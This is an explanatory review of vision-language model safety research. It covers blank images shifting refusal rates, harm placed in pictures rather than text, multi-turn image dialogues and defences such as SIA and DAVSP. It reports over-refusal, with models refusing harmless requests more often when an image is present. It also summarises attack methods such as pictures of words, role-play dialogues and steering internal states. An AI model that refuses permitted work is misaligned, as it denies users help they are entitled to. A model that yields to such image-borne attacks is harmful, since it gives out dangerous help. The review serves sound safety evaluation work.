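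A further test measured an internal signal that distinguishes requests a model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. In three of the five models, this signal had shifted in the expected direction before the model wrote its first word. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA-Mixed it hadn't shifted, even though the refusal rate had changed. The image may affect those two models by another route, or only after the reply has begun.

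In the most direct test, the team measured the average change that the blank image makes to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state at the last position before the reply. Adding that change to requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65 of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. This is good evidence that the internal change causes refusals, but the test covered only one model, and the change accounts for only about half of the image's effect there.

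Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know whether the image also alters the model's judgement of harm. In the LLaVA models, the image comes before the request, so it could change both how the model reads the request and what it finally decides. The late effect is fairly well established for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Why some models loosen and others tighten

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) found that a blank image raised the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of unsafe replies from 1.91 to 56.87 percent on one set of harmful requests. On another set, made up of prompts designed to get past safeguards, the share rose only from 12.73 to 23.94 percent. *VLM-Guard* (2025) also reports a rise for LLaVA, from 15 to 34 percent.

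Both these studies tested the image only on harmful requests, so their results can't show whether it made models less willing to refuse or less able to recognise harm. They also tested mainly LLaVA and closely related models, which may explain why people came to think that images weaken safety.

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect in models with extra safety training. Adding a white image to safe instructions raised refusals from 17.62 to 42.15 percent in one model and from 37.95 to 48.65 percent in another. The extra training used about 2,000 unsafe examples with images, most paired with a simple refusal as the correct reply, and only about 1,000 harmless ones. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models learned to treat images in general as a warning sign.

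The two LLaVA models in the blank-image study fit this explanation well. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, made both from the same language model. They made "Clean" by removing training examples that a filter had flagged as harmful, and "Mixed" by adding safety examples with images, the kind that Ding and colleagues studied. The blank image made Clean much looser (−0.85) and Mixed stricter (+0.48).

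Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain why the direction differs. Training seems the most likely reason, since models with nearly the same design can move in opposite directions. In another such pair, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter with the blank image (+0.52), while the version trained for reasoning became looser (−0.54). But these are only a few pairs of models, and most developers don't publish enough about their training data to test the idea more widely.

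### The disagreement with Li and colleagues

Another 2026 study, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, seems to say the opposite. Li, Zhang and colleagues at the Tokyo company SB Intuitions tested ten open vision-language models and concluded that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues quote this sentence and call it incorrect.

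Li and colleagues paired 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions, including no image and a blank one. On average, the blank image appeared to make little difference. The models refused 92.6 percent of the harmful requests without an image and 92.5 percent with a blank one. They also refused 2.6 percent of ordinary safe requests without an image and 4.6 percent with a blank one.

The two studies have several models in common, so it's possible to compare their results directly. In each cell, the figure on the left is for text only and the one on the right is for the same requests with a blank image:

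| Model | Harmful refused, Zhang | Harmful refused, Li | Harmless refused, Zhang | Harmless refused, Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 85.6% → 95.6% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 6.1% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9% → 98.5% | 97.0% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | 2.0% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1% → 97.9% | 97.8% → 97.0% | 40.6% → 42.5% | 1.1% → 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 98.3% | 87.4% → 83.9% | 2.4% → 3.1% |
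| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% → 89.6% | 92.3% → 91.2% | 31.5% → 27.8% | 3.0% → 3.3% |

The two teams got similar results on harmful requests, with InternVL as a partial exception. Their results differed widely on harmless requests, mostly because of how each team chose them. Li and colleagues used everyday requests that models almost always answer, while Zhang and colleagues used requests that sound risky. For the harmful requests, Li and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of their ten models refused when sent as plain text.

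Moving a model's refusal threshold has little visible effect on requests far from the threshold. If a model becomes stricter by half a standard deviation, its refusal rate rises from 50 percent to about 69 percent on requests near the threshold, but only from 2 percent to about 6 percent, or from 97 percent to about 99 percent, on requests far from it. The same change can therefore look like a large problem or like noise, depending on which requests a test uses.

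Applying the signal detection formulas to Li and colleagues' percentages gives a threshold shift of about +0.58 for Qwen3-VL-2B and +0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with the +0.73 and +0.52 that Zhang and colleagues report. Li and colleagues also noticed the effect in the smaller model, and suggest that images switch it into a stricter mode.

Li and colleagues' average could also easily have been different with another sample of models. Their ten include none of the models that loosened most in the blank-image study (LLaVA-Clean, MiMo-VL and GLM-4.6V-Flash). The closest is an older GLM model, whose refusal of harmful requests fell from 79.2 to 71.8 percent with a blank image.

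Still, Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the other conclusion incorrect. Li and colleagues wrote "primarily" and limited their claim to harmful requests that most models refuse. The blank-image data support a version of that claim. In all 22 settings, the gap in refusal between harmful and harmless text was larger than any change the blank image caused. For LLaVA-Clean, the image changed refusal by as much as 32.5 points, which is a large effect but smaller than the 41-point gap between the two kinds of text.

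The internal evidence doesn't conflict much either. Li and colleagues looked for the individual computing units, or neurons, that cause a model to refuse. They found 48 to 130 per model using text, and disabling them lowered refusal of direct harmful requests by an average of 43 points. With harmful pictures, they found at most nine per model, and disabling those changed refusal of the same requests by about one point. But in the picture search, they looked for neurons that distinguish harmful pictures from safe ones, so a neuron that reacts to every picture wouldn't stand out. A blank image might well act through the same neurons that handle refusal of text, though neither team tested this.

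The studies conflict over photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that a photograph has about the same effect as a blank image. In Li and colleagues' data, attaching an ordinary photograph raised refusal of safe requests to 13.9 percent on average, three times the rate with a blank image. One possible reason is that a model may respond that the photograph is irrelevant to the question, and the judge may count this as a refusal. If so, the extra refusals annoy users but don't reflect a change in how the model handles risk.

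Neither study shows how often this matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested harmless requests that are unusually likely to trigger refusals, so ordinary users would see a much smaller rise in over-refusal than the 34 points in that study. Li and colleagues kept harmful requests that most models refuse outright, so their results probably understate the effect on less obviously harmful ones.

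It's also unclear whether the largest commercial models behave this way, since both teams tested only open models. The evidence on whether the problem fades as models grow is mixed. In the blank-image study, the three largest models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, all shifted by 0.13 or less in either direction, but Li and colleagues' figures for Gemma-4-31B, a model of similar size, imply a shift of nearly half a standard deviation towards refusal.

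## When the picture carries the harm

A blank image can affect a refusal only by being there, but most pictures people send also have content. The picture might illustrate a request that is already harmful in the text, or contain the harmful request itself. The picture and the text might also be harmless separately but dangerous together. A text-only safety score is a fair guide only when the harm is already in the text.

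### Text, picture or combination

Suppose someone asks for help forging a doctor's note to get out of work and attaches a photo of a clinic's reception desk. The harm is in the text, because the request would be just as improper without the photo. A model that refuses the text alone should also refuse it with the photo attached. A text-only test misses only how adding a picture changes the model's response, though that effect can be sizeable.

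The same person could instead write the request on paper, photograph it and type only "Please help me with this". Or they could send a picture of someone spraying graffiti on a train and ask what equipment they'd need. The typed words are harmless in both cases, so a text-only test can't detect the harm in the picture. Testers could type out what the picture shows, but a model that refuses the typed version may still comply when given the picture. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) describes earlier analyses which found that when a model converts a picture into the internal form its language model uses, the result can fall outside the region where the language model's safety mechanism activates. This might also be why Li and colleagues found far fewer refusal neurons with harmful pictures than with harmful text.

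In the last case, neither the text nor the image is harmful alone. Lee and colleagues describe a freezing user who asks for the warmest spot to put their hands and sends a photo that shows an open fire. In an example from *SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a user sends a photo of a painting in a gallery and asks which brush to use to add to it. The model has no forbidden content to detect, so it has to work out what would happen if the user followed its advice. A text-only test would be misleading here, because recommending a warm spot or a soft brush is a good reply to the typed question.

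Lee and colleagues point out that in many image benchmarks the typed question reveals the risk in the picture, so a defence that reads only the text can look as good as one that also examines the picture.

### Pictures of words, and the early benchmarks

The photographed note is hard to classify because its content is text but it reaches the model as pixels. A person would treat the typed and photographed versions as the same request, but a filter that checks only typed messages would miss the photo. It therefore makes sense to count pictures of words as image inputs when estimating an overall violation rate. They should also have their own rate, because models respond to them quite differently than to pictures of scenes.

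Early image benchmarks showed this difference. MM-SafetyBench, first published in 2023, has 5,040 examples covering 13 harmful scenarios. Its images are computer-generated scenes, pictures of words, or a combination of the two. FigStep has 500 examples that put harmful requests into pictures of text. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on both benchmarks. The model failed to resist 13.6 percent of MM-SafetyBench's scenes, 34.5 percent of its pictures of words and 57.0 percent of FigStep's examples.

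Later open models still fail on this kind of material. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) reused part of MM-SafetyBench in *Lingua-SafetyBench* and found attack success rates in English and Chinese of 27.07 percent for Llama-3.2-V, 37.34 percent for InternVL3.5 and 62.48 percent for MiniCPM-V-4.5. They used a different selection of items and a different judge from the earlier test, so these figures don't show whether models have improved.

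### Harm in the text compared with harm in the picture

Lingua-SafetyBench has 100,440 harmful text-and-picture pairs in ten languages. About half put the harm in the text and add a harmless picture on the same subject. The other half put the harm in the picture and add a question that looks innocent. The requests don't use elaborate tricks. GPT-5 judged the replies, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93.41 percent of a sample of 3,840.

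Across 11 small and medium-sized open models, attacks succeeded 47.18 percent of the time when the text carried the harm and 32.25 percent when the picture did. Both halves of the benchmark include a picture, so the comparison shows only that it matters where the harm is. It doesn't show whether adding a picture to a text request makes an attack more likely to succeed.

Shi and colleagues tested that separately. They took the requests with harmful text and ran them on three models without the picture, with an image of random noise, and with the original related picture. These are the attack success rates in English and Chinese:

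| Model | Text alone | Text with noise image | Text with related picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 23.91% | 51.26% | 49.20% |
| Llama-3.2-V | 11.35% | 13.10% | 20.87% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 22.15% | 38.71% | 61.26% |
| Average | 19.14% | 34.36% | 43.78% |

Adding the related picture, which was itself harmless, more than doubled the average rate. In the other eight languages, the average rose less, from 28.18 to 47.91 percent. For these three models, a text-only score would make image requests look safer than they are.

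The true effect is probably smaller than the table implies. Shi and colleagues wrote the questions to go with the pictures, so a model given only the question might ask which picture the user means, and the judge would count that reply as safe. For InternVL3.5, the noise image had about as much effect as the related picture, so the picture's content may not have mattered much for that model.

### Why the 15-point difference is hard to interpret

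The two halves of Lingua-SafetyBench contain different requests from different sources, and the result depends heavily on the source. Some requests in both halves come from VLGuard, an older dataset that the makers of the LLaVA-Mixed model built for safety training. Shi and colleagues generated others from scratch. The rates below are again for English and Chinese:

| Model | VLGuard, harm in text | VLGuard, harm in picture | New requests, harm in text | New requests, harm in picture |
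|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 4.61% | 46.35% | 61.00% | 24.02% |
| Llama-3.2-V | 12.21% | 35.66% | 21.01% | 18.15% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 12.67% | 49.50% | 73.64% | 27.21% |

The VLGuard requests succeeded far more often on all three models when the harm was in the picture, but the new requests succeeded more often when it was in the text. New requests make up about two thirds of the half with harmful text, while VLGuard supplies less than a tenth, so the new requests largely determine the average. Perhaps the models had seen VLGuard's text during training, which Shi and colleagues can't rule out. Whatever the reason, the 15-point difference may reflect the choice of requests more than how models treat text and pictures.

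The scoring may also undercount failures when the harm is in the picture. For that half of the benchmark, the judge's instructions include the typed question and the model's reply, but not the picture. A reply that is harmful only in light of the picture could therefore pass as safe.

A model can also get a good score by misunderstanding the picture. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a model read the picture correctly and gave harmful help when the question was in English, but misread the picture and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply when the question was in Arabic. This may be why attacks with the harm in the picture succeeded slightly more often in English and Chinese (34.39 percent) than in the other languages (31.72 percent), while the opposite was true of attacks with the harm in the text. If so, some of these models are safe only because they are bad at reading pictures, and their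 attack success rates could rise as they get better at it.

The kind of picture made a clearer difference. Attacks succeeded 21.21 percent of the time with pure scenes, 35.49 percent with pictures of words and 40.05 percent with pictures that combined the two. All seven model families followed this order, and so did three stronger models that the team tested separately. The words in these pictures are short phrases that name the harmful subject, so they may make it clearer what the user wants. When the picture shows only a scene, a model can more easily respond with a vague description that is of no use to the user.

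### Stronger models in English and Chinese

Newer and stronger models do worse when the harm is in the picture, at least in English and Chinese:

| Model | Harm in text | Harm in picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, small models | 67.77% | 43.58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, small models | 49.65% | 37.78% |
| Qwen3-VL, small models | 23.79% | 26.37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.33% | 25.33% |
| Gemini-3 | 14.67% | 24.67% |

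From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, the success rate of attacks on the small models fell by 44 points when the harm was in the text but only 17 when it was in the picture. This may be because developers have put more effort into training models to refuse harmful text, or because that effort carries over poorly to pictures. A buyer who saw only the improvement on harmful text would overestimate how much safer the newer models are with pictures.

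The pattern reverses in the other eight languages, where attacks on Gemini-3 succeeded 28.08 percent of the time when the harm was in the text and 22.58 percent when it was in the picture. So pictures are the weaker point for the stronger models in English and Chinese, but not in general.

### When the text and the picture are both harmless

Lingua-SafetyBench has no separate category for harmless text and a harmless picture that become dangerous together. A smaller benchmark, SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output"), consists of such cases, including the fire and the painting. Ordinary open models do very badly on SIUO. In Lee and colleagues' November 2026 audit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied safely in 26.3 percent of cases and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 13.2 percent.

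These low scores are easy to raise. Lee and colleagues took 700 photographs and had another model write two questions about each, one harmless and one that was dangerous only with that photograph. They then trained both models on these 1,400 examples, pairing the harmless questions with helpful answers and the dangerous ones with refusals. For comparison, they tested Pragma-VL, a method that uses about 123,000 annotated examples and several stages of training.

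| Model and training | Safe replies on SIUO | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1,400 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no extra training | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1,400 examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

SIUO has only about 160 cases, so the differences in safe replies between the two methods could be due to chance. The differences in over-refusal are much larger, but the safety scores don't reflect them. Lee and colleagues detected these refusals by looking for set phrases, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

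The simpler method wins this comparison partly because its training examples closely resemble the test, whereas Pragma-VL is designed to improve safety more broadly. Lee and colleagues therefore don't claim their training is better. They argue that if 1,400 examples can match the score of a far more elaborate method, the score can't show how deeply either method changed the model.

Their tests of a trained model's internal state support this. Several standard methods detected harmful combinations of text and picture almost perfectly from that state, but removing the signals they relied on either left the refusals intact or made the model incoherent. Detecting harm and refusing therefore seem to be partly separate, as Husieva and Alvarez found in conversations. Lee and colleagues also lowered the share of safe replies by up to 65 points by changing the internal state in a different way, without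 retraining. This is a serious weakness for open models, which anyone can modify, but it matters less for closed models because users can't reach their internals.

### What Google and OpenAI report

OpenAI and Google both test image inputs before releasing a model, but their published results are of limited use for comparing images with text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe replies more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its one decline, on hate, was not statistically significant. On text alone, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors in both formats, apart from a significant improvement on erotic images. So progress on images has roughly kept up with progress on text.

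These results don't show whether the models are equally safe in both formats, because the two sets of tests differ in difficulty. OpenAI builds its main text tests from real conversations that its earlier models handled poorly. It described the equivalent text set for GPT-5 as "highly multiturn". A lower score on these conversations than on images therefore wouldn't show that images are safer than single text messages.

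The image tests may also be too easy. OpenAI introduced its harder text tests because models were nearing perfect scores on the old ones, but its image tests date from the launch of ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, reports in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations* that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 96.8 and 100 percent across six categories. If those figures are right, scores had little room to improve even before the GPT-6 models.

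Google publishes the changes in its safety scores, not the scores themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports changes from Gemini 3 Pro of +0.10 percent for text safety and −0.33 percent for image inputs. The card describes these as changes in performance, which would mean that image safety got slightly worse. But it also labels the text figure "non-egregious", which makes more sense if a plus sign means more violations, and then image safety got slightly better. Both changes are tiny either way, and neither shows whether images were riskier than text to begin with. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer Google's newest model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October.

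Outside testers have found larger problems. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports that models that did well on standard benchmarks did much worse under adversarial testing, with text alone and with images. A high score for image inputs can therefore overstate safety, much as a high text score can.

### Two defences and their costs

If models refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures, one defence is to turn the picture into text. Na and colleagues' method, SIA, does this without retraining the model. The model first describes the picture, then guesses what the user intends, guided by five worked examples, and then answers using both the description and the guess.

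On SIUO, SIA raised Gemma-3-4B's share of safe replies from 28.14 to 62.28 percent. Describing the picture without guessing the user's intent raised it to 48.50 percent. This fits the idea that refusal learned from text works better once the picture is in words, but SIA's instructions also ask for a safe and responsible answer, which may account for some of the gain.

The tradeoff varied by model. LLaVA-1.6-7B's share of safe replies rose from 19.28 to 51.50 percent, but its score for effective answers fell from 92.17 to 77.84. Gemma's effectiveness score rose slightly. Na and colleagues measured effectiveness on the same dangerous cases, so their scores don't show how often SIA makes a model refuse a harmless request. One of the five worked examples gives some reason to worry about such refusals. Someone asks what is written on the signs of protesters on the left of a picture, and the example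 treats the question as a possible attempt to target people for their politics, though a user with poor eyesight might ask the same thing.

DAVSP, Zhang and colleagues' method, instead adds a trained border around every picture and a safety instruction to the text. With DAVSP, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 98.72 percent of MM-SafetyBench's combined pictures, up from 65.54 percent. The researchers had trained the border on other examples from that benchmark, so FigStep is a fairer test. Resistance on FigStep rose from 43.00 to 84.20 percent.

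The border made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The model's score on MME, a general test of image understanding, fell by about 12 percent, from 1,818 to 1,602. Some of the drop may come from refusals of harmless questions, which presumably earn no credit, but the score doesn't separate refusals from mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this drawback by using an existing method to have the model check its own first reply, then adding the border only if that reply looked unsafe. Resistance on FigStep was 86.80 percent, and general ability was about the same as without any defence. Most of the gain came from the self-check, which reached 80.80 percent alone. However, self-checks may do less for stronger models. When Shi and colleagues had Gemini-3 check its own replies, attack success in English and Chinese fell only from 19.67 to 16.67 percent.

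## Images and conversation together

People who send a model a photo often ask several questions about it. If conversations and images each raise the violation rate, a conversation about an image could be the riskiest format. But the two effects might overlap, because adding an image to a text conversation doesn't cause more violations on requests that already succeed there. An image could even offset some of the risk from the conversation if it makes the model more cautious.

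### Four rates to compare

To find out, testers would send the same requests to the same model in four ways: as one message and as a conversation, each with and without an image. Three of the rates then give a prediction for the fourth. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 10% | 20% |
| Conversation | 30% | 40% if the effects add up |

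Here the conversation adds 20 percentage points to the violation rate and the image adds 10, so the two together should give 40 percent if the effects add up. A higher rate would mean that they strengthen each other, and a lower rate would mean that they overlap. But this comparison depends on the scale. The conversation also triples the rate and the image doubles it, which would give 60 percent if the effects multiplied, so a measured rate of 50 percent would be more than the sum and less than the product. Percentage points are the better scale here, as in the formula for the overall violation rate.

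Testers would also need to include a blank image in both rows. They would need to use requests whose harm is in the text, because a harmful picture has no exact text-only version.

The test platform *MUSE* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. It can change the format of messages between turns while keeping the attacker's goal the same. The paper reports 11,700 runs with 200 goals and six models. Most other studies test either long conversations or image inputs, but not both.

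### How violation rates rise in SafeMT

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of conversation when an image is always present. They collected 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, and had other models turn each request into four dialogues, with two, four, six and eight turns. The resulting 8,000 dialogues use role play, a change of topic and two other techniques. The tested model reads the dialogue and writes the last reply.

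These are the attack success rates for six of the 17 models:

| Model | One prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.39% | 35.79% | 46.80% | 49.25% | 50.83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.45% | 32.15% | 33.90% | 36.00% | 42.80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.50% | 47.20% | 50.61% | 50.93% | 54.76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.30% | 25.45% | 47.60% | 47.20% | 48.30% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 10.68% | 19.08% | 30.16% | 35.30% | 42.23% |
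| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.40% | 42.36% | 54.09% | 51.45% | 54.24% |

Across all 17 models, the average rose from 19 percent for one prompt to 33 percent at two turns and 49 percent at eight. Ten models rose most at the second turn, and the other seven rose most between two and four turns. So testers could detect much of this gap with very short conversations, which take few resources to run.

The size of the rise is less certain. Zhu and colleagues chose some of the requests because three small models had "intercepted" them, which probably means the models refused. Selecting requests that fail as single prompts lowers the starting rate. One of those three models was Gemma-3-4B, and the Gemma family had the largest increases at the second turn, between 24 and 27 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute these increases to a weakness of Gemma in conversation, but the selection may explain part of them.

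The dialogues are also somewhat artificial. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both sides in advance, and the researchers then edited out refusals. A tested model therefore continues a conversation in which the assistant has always cooperated, even if the model itself would have refused at the second message. Some reminders of safety rules remained after the editing, which could push the rates the other way. People who checked a sample of the dialogues judged 84.6 percent of the sample reasonable.

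GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and agreed with people 89 percent of the time. Some of the failures it counts are mild. For example, financial advice counts as unsafe without a disclaimer that it isn't professional advice, and every model failed on more than 65 percent of these requests. The models are also old now, so the shape of the curve is probably more useful than the levels.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a single Safety Index for conversations, which gives more weight to early failures and penalises inconsistency. If the formula uses the number of turns directly, about 70 percent of the weight goes to the single prompt and less than 0.1 percent to the eight-turn dialogue. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B get the same index, 0.6223, although GPT-4o's eight-turn rate is five points higher. A buyer who saw only this index would learn little about long conversations.

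### Removing the image from a conversation

SafeMT does not test the same dialogues with and without images, but it does compare four-turn dialogues with different kinds of images on 14 open models. The average attack success rate was 49 percent for role play with a relevant picture, 46 percent for attacks that replace a sensitive word with a picture, 33 percent for dialogues with an image of random noise, and 26 percent for single prompts. This suggests that relevant pictures make attacks in a conversation more effective, but Zhu and colleagues treat noise as a separate attack method, so the dialogues may differ in more than the picture.

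They also replaced the images in another benchmark with detailed descriptions. All the open models they compared except Llama-3.2-90B were safer with the descriptions. The tests used single prompts, though, so the result belongs in the top row of the table above.

In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing images from 756 unsafe dialogues, which an automated attacker had produced against GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. For every turn with an image, they resent the text without the image, collected a new reply and had a judge score the risk from 1 to 5. The number of turns scoring 4 or 5 fell from 652 to 411, and the average score fell by 0.375.

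The images probably made these conversations more dangerous, but the comparison is biased toward showing this. The attacks in all the dialogues had already succeeded with images, so some would have failed on a second run even with the images. Rerunning them with the images attached would show how many. The attacker also wrote the text to go with the pictures, and a question about "this device" makes little sense without one.

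A picture earlier in the conversation can also make a model safer. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) tested models that first use an image tool, which returns a picture, and then receive a harmful request from MM-SafetyBench. Attacks succeeded far less often than when the models answered directly. When the researchers kept an earlier turn but removed the returned picture, the success rate stayed close to that for direct answers, so the protection seems to depend on both the turn and the picture.

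### Danger that builds up and danger stated at the start

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs every unsafe conversation with a harmless one about the same picture, because safety in a conversation about an image takes more than refusing more often. Each conversation has three user messages, and in the unsafe ones the danger arises in one of two ways.

In the escalation case, the harmful and harmless versions share the first two messages and differ only in the third. A user might ask about hikers near a cliff edge, then ask how close each one stands, and finally ask either something that reveals a plan to hurt them or a question about safety equipment. In the other case, the user states a harmful goal at the start, and the later messages sound innocent but still serve that goal. The harmless version changes only the opening, so a model that judges the last message alone would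 treat both versions alike and get one of them wrong.

GPT-5-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5, rating safety in the unsafe conversations and helpfulness in the harmless ones. These scores aren't violation rates, and the safety score also drops if a model refuses before there is any sign of harm.

| Model | Safety, escalation | Safety, harmful opening | Helpfulness, escalation pairs | Helpfulness, opening pairs |
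|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 3.45 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 3.48 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 3.55 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.53 | 2.78 |

Nine of the 15 models, including all four from OpenAI, scored lower in escalating conversations than in ones where the harmful goal came first. The reverse was true for the other six, which were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four of the open models. So a benchmark with only escalating conversations would miss that some models stop taking an early threat into account once the questions sound normal.

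Models also failed to act on dangers they could identify. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to choose the best description of the user's goal in conversations with a harmful opening, it was right 88 percent of the time, but its safety score on those conversations was only 2.85. Other researchers found a similar gap between detecting harm and refusing in text conversations.

#### Over-refusal

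Caution can make a model less helpful in harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best safety score under escalation, but its helpfulness fell to 2.75 when the user opened with a harmless goal and then asked the same follow-up questions as the harmful user. In this setup, it correctly identified harmful goals 96 percent of the time but harmless ones only 73 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 identified them 94 and 87 percent of the time, respectively, and was the most helpful model in both setups.

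Vague or wrong answers also lower helpfulness scores, however, not just refusals. Liu and colleagues also capped replies at 128 tokens, which may have cut off replies from models that write at length. The scores are good evidence of a tradeoff, but they don't show how many harmless requests each model refused.

Adding the same extra instructions to every message raised Qwen3-VL-8B's safety score under escalation from 2.42 to 3.74, with almost no change in helpfulness. But with harmful openings, the share of harmful goals the model identified fell from 76 to 54 percent. It seems to have become more careful in how it answers without getting better at understanding what the user wants.

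#### The same conversations in words

Liu and colleagues also rewrote every conversation as text, replacing the image with a description of its relevant details. The stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and the three Claude models, were more cautious with the actual image than with the description. Most were also less helpful with the image, especially in conversations that began with a stated goal. This looks a lot like a stricter refusal threshold, which a blank image also produced in some models.

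This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that images made conversations more dangerous, but the two teams removed the image in different ways. Huang and colleagues deleted it and left the text unchanged, which can make a harmful question too vague to answer. Liu and colleagues replaced specific details with general categories, so a question about one house in a photo becomes one about waterfront properties. A model may be right to treat the general question less cautiously.

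MTMCS-Bench also has no single-turn version, so it can't supply all four rates either. Conversation clearly adds risk to image requests in SafeMT, but whether an image adds risk to a conversation seems to depend on the model and the image's role in the conversation. Anyone estimating an overall violation rate should measure conversations with images directly instead of adding the separate effects. MTMCS-Bench uses ordinary photographs, and a newer benchmark, *DailySafe* (2026), likewise tests whether models can use evidence from earlier messages and images to make safe decisions in everyday tasks.

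### The chance of a first failure at each turn

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so a higher failure rate doesn't show that the model becomes weaker. To check whether it does, testers can calculate the hazard rate, the chance of a first failure at a given turn among conversations with no earlier failure. If n conversations reach turn t without a failure and d of them fail at that turn, the hazard rate is d/n.

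Here is an invented example with 100 conversations of four turns each:

| Turn | No failure so far | First failures at this turn | Hazard | Still without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% |
| 4 | 54 | 9 | 17% | 45% |

Turns 2 and 3 have the same number of first failures, but the hazard is higher at turn 3 because fewer conversations are left. The last column, survival, also equals the product of (1 − hazard) across the turns. If the hazard stayed constant, survival would still fall, but the model would be no weaker at the end than at the start.

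The hazard can fall even if the model doesn't recover, because the easiest requests tend to succeed early and drop out of the count, leaving the harder ones. Similarly, it may rise because attackers save the harmful request for the end.

The SafeMT curve can't provide these rates. Its four-turn and eight-turn dialogues are separate conversations, and a request can succeed at two and eight turns but fail at four and six.

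### Training on conversations with images

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach to measure whether training can prevent or delay failures. They first trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, on 12,934 example dialogues with safe and helpful replies. In a second stage, with 2,000 more dialogues, a tutor model scored each reply and wrote the next attack in response to it. The reward for a conversation combined the average score of its replies with the lowest score, so a single bad reply reduced the reward even when the average was good.

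The test set has 3,227 conversations of up to ten turns. Hu and colleagues publish survival curves rather than a hazard for each turn, so the last row below gives the constant hazard per turn that would produce their eight-turn survival figures.

| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with any unsafe reply | 82.06% | 32.18% | 67.85% | 28.21% |
| Unsafe final reply | 55.65% | 2.55% | 44.31% | 3.37% |
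| Estimated survival through turn 8 | 5.98% | 67.66% | 12.91% | 71.22% |
| Equivalent hazard per turn | 30% | 5% | 23% | 4% |

Survival is lower than you might expect from the first row, partly because it estimates the outcome if every conversation lasted eight turns. The default definition of failure is also strict, since it includes refusals that offer no explanation or alternative. That strictness doesn't account for the improvement, because ten-turn survival rose from 4 to 71 percent under the default definition and from 9 to 80 percent when those refusals didn't count as failures.

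After training, the 3B model gave an unsafe final reply in fewer than 3 percent of conversations but at least one unsafe reply in 32 percent. Most of the remaining failures therefore come before the final reply, and a test that scores only that reply would miss them. This is somewhat at odds with the claim by Hu and colleagues that training shifts failures towards later turns.

SafeMT tests the training on dialogues that another team wrote. Training lowered the 3B model's attack success rate from 25.55 to 6.15 percent at two turns, from 41.85 to 16.65 percent at four, and from 33.50 to 20.75 percent at eight. The reduction at eight turns was about half as large as at four, and the trained model's attack success rate still rose as dialogues got longer.

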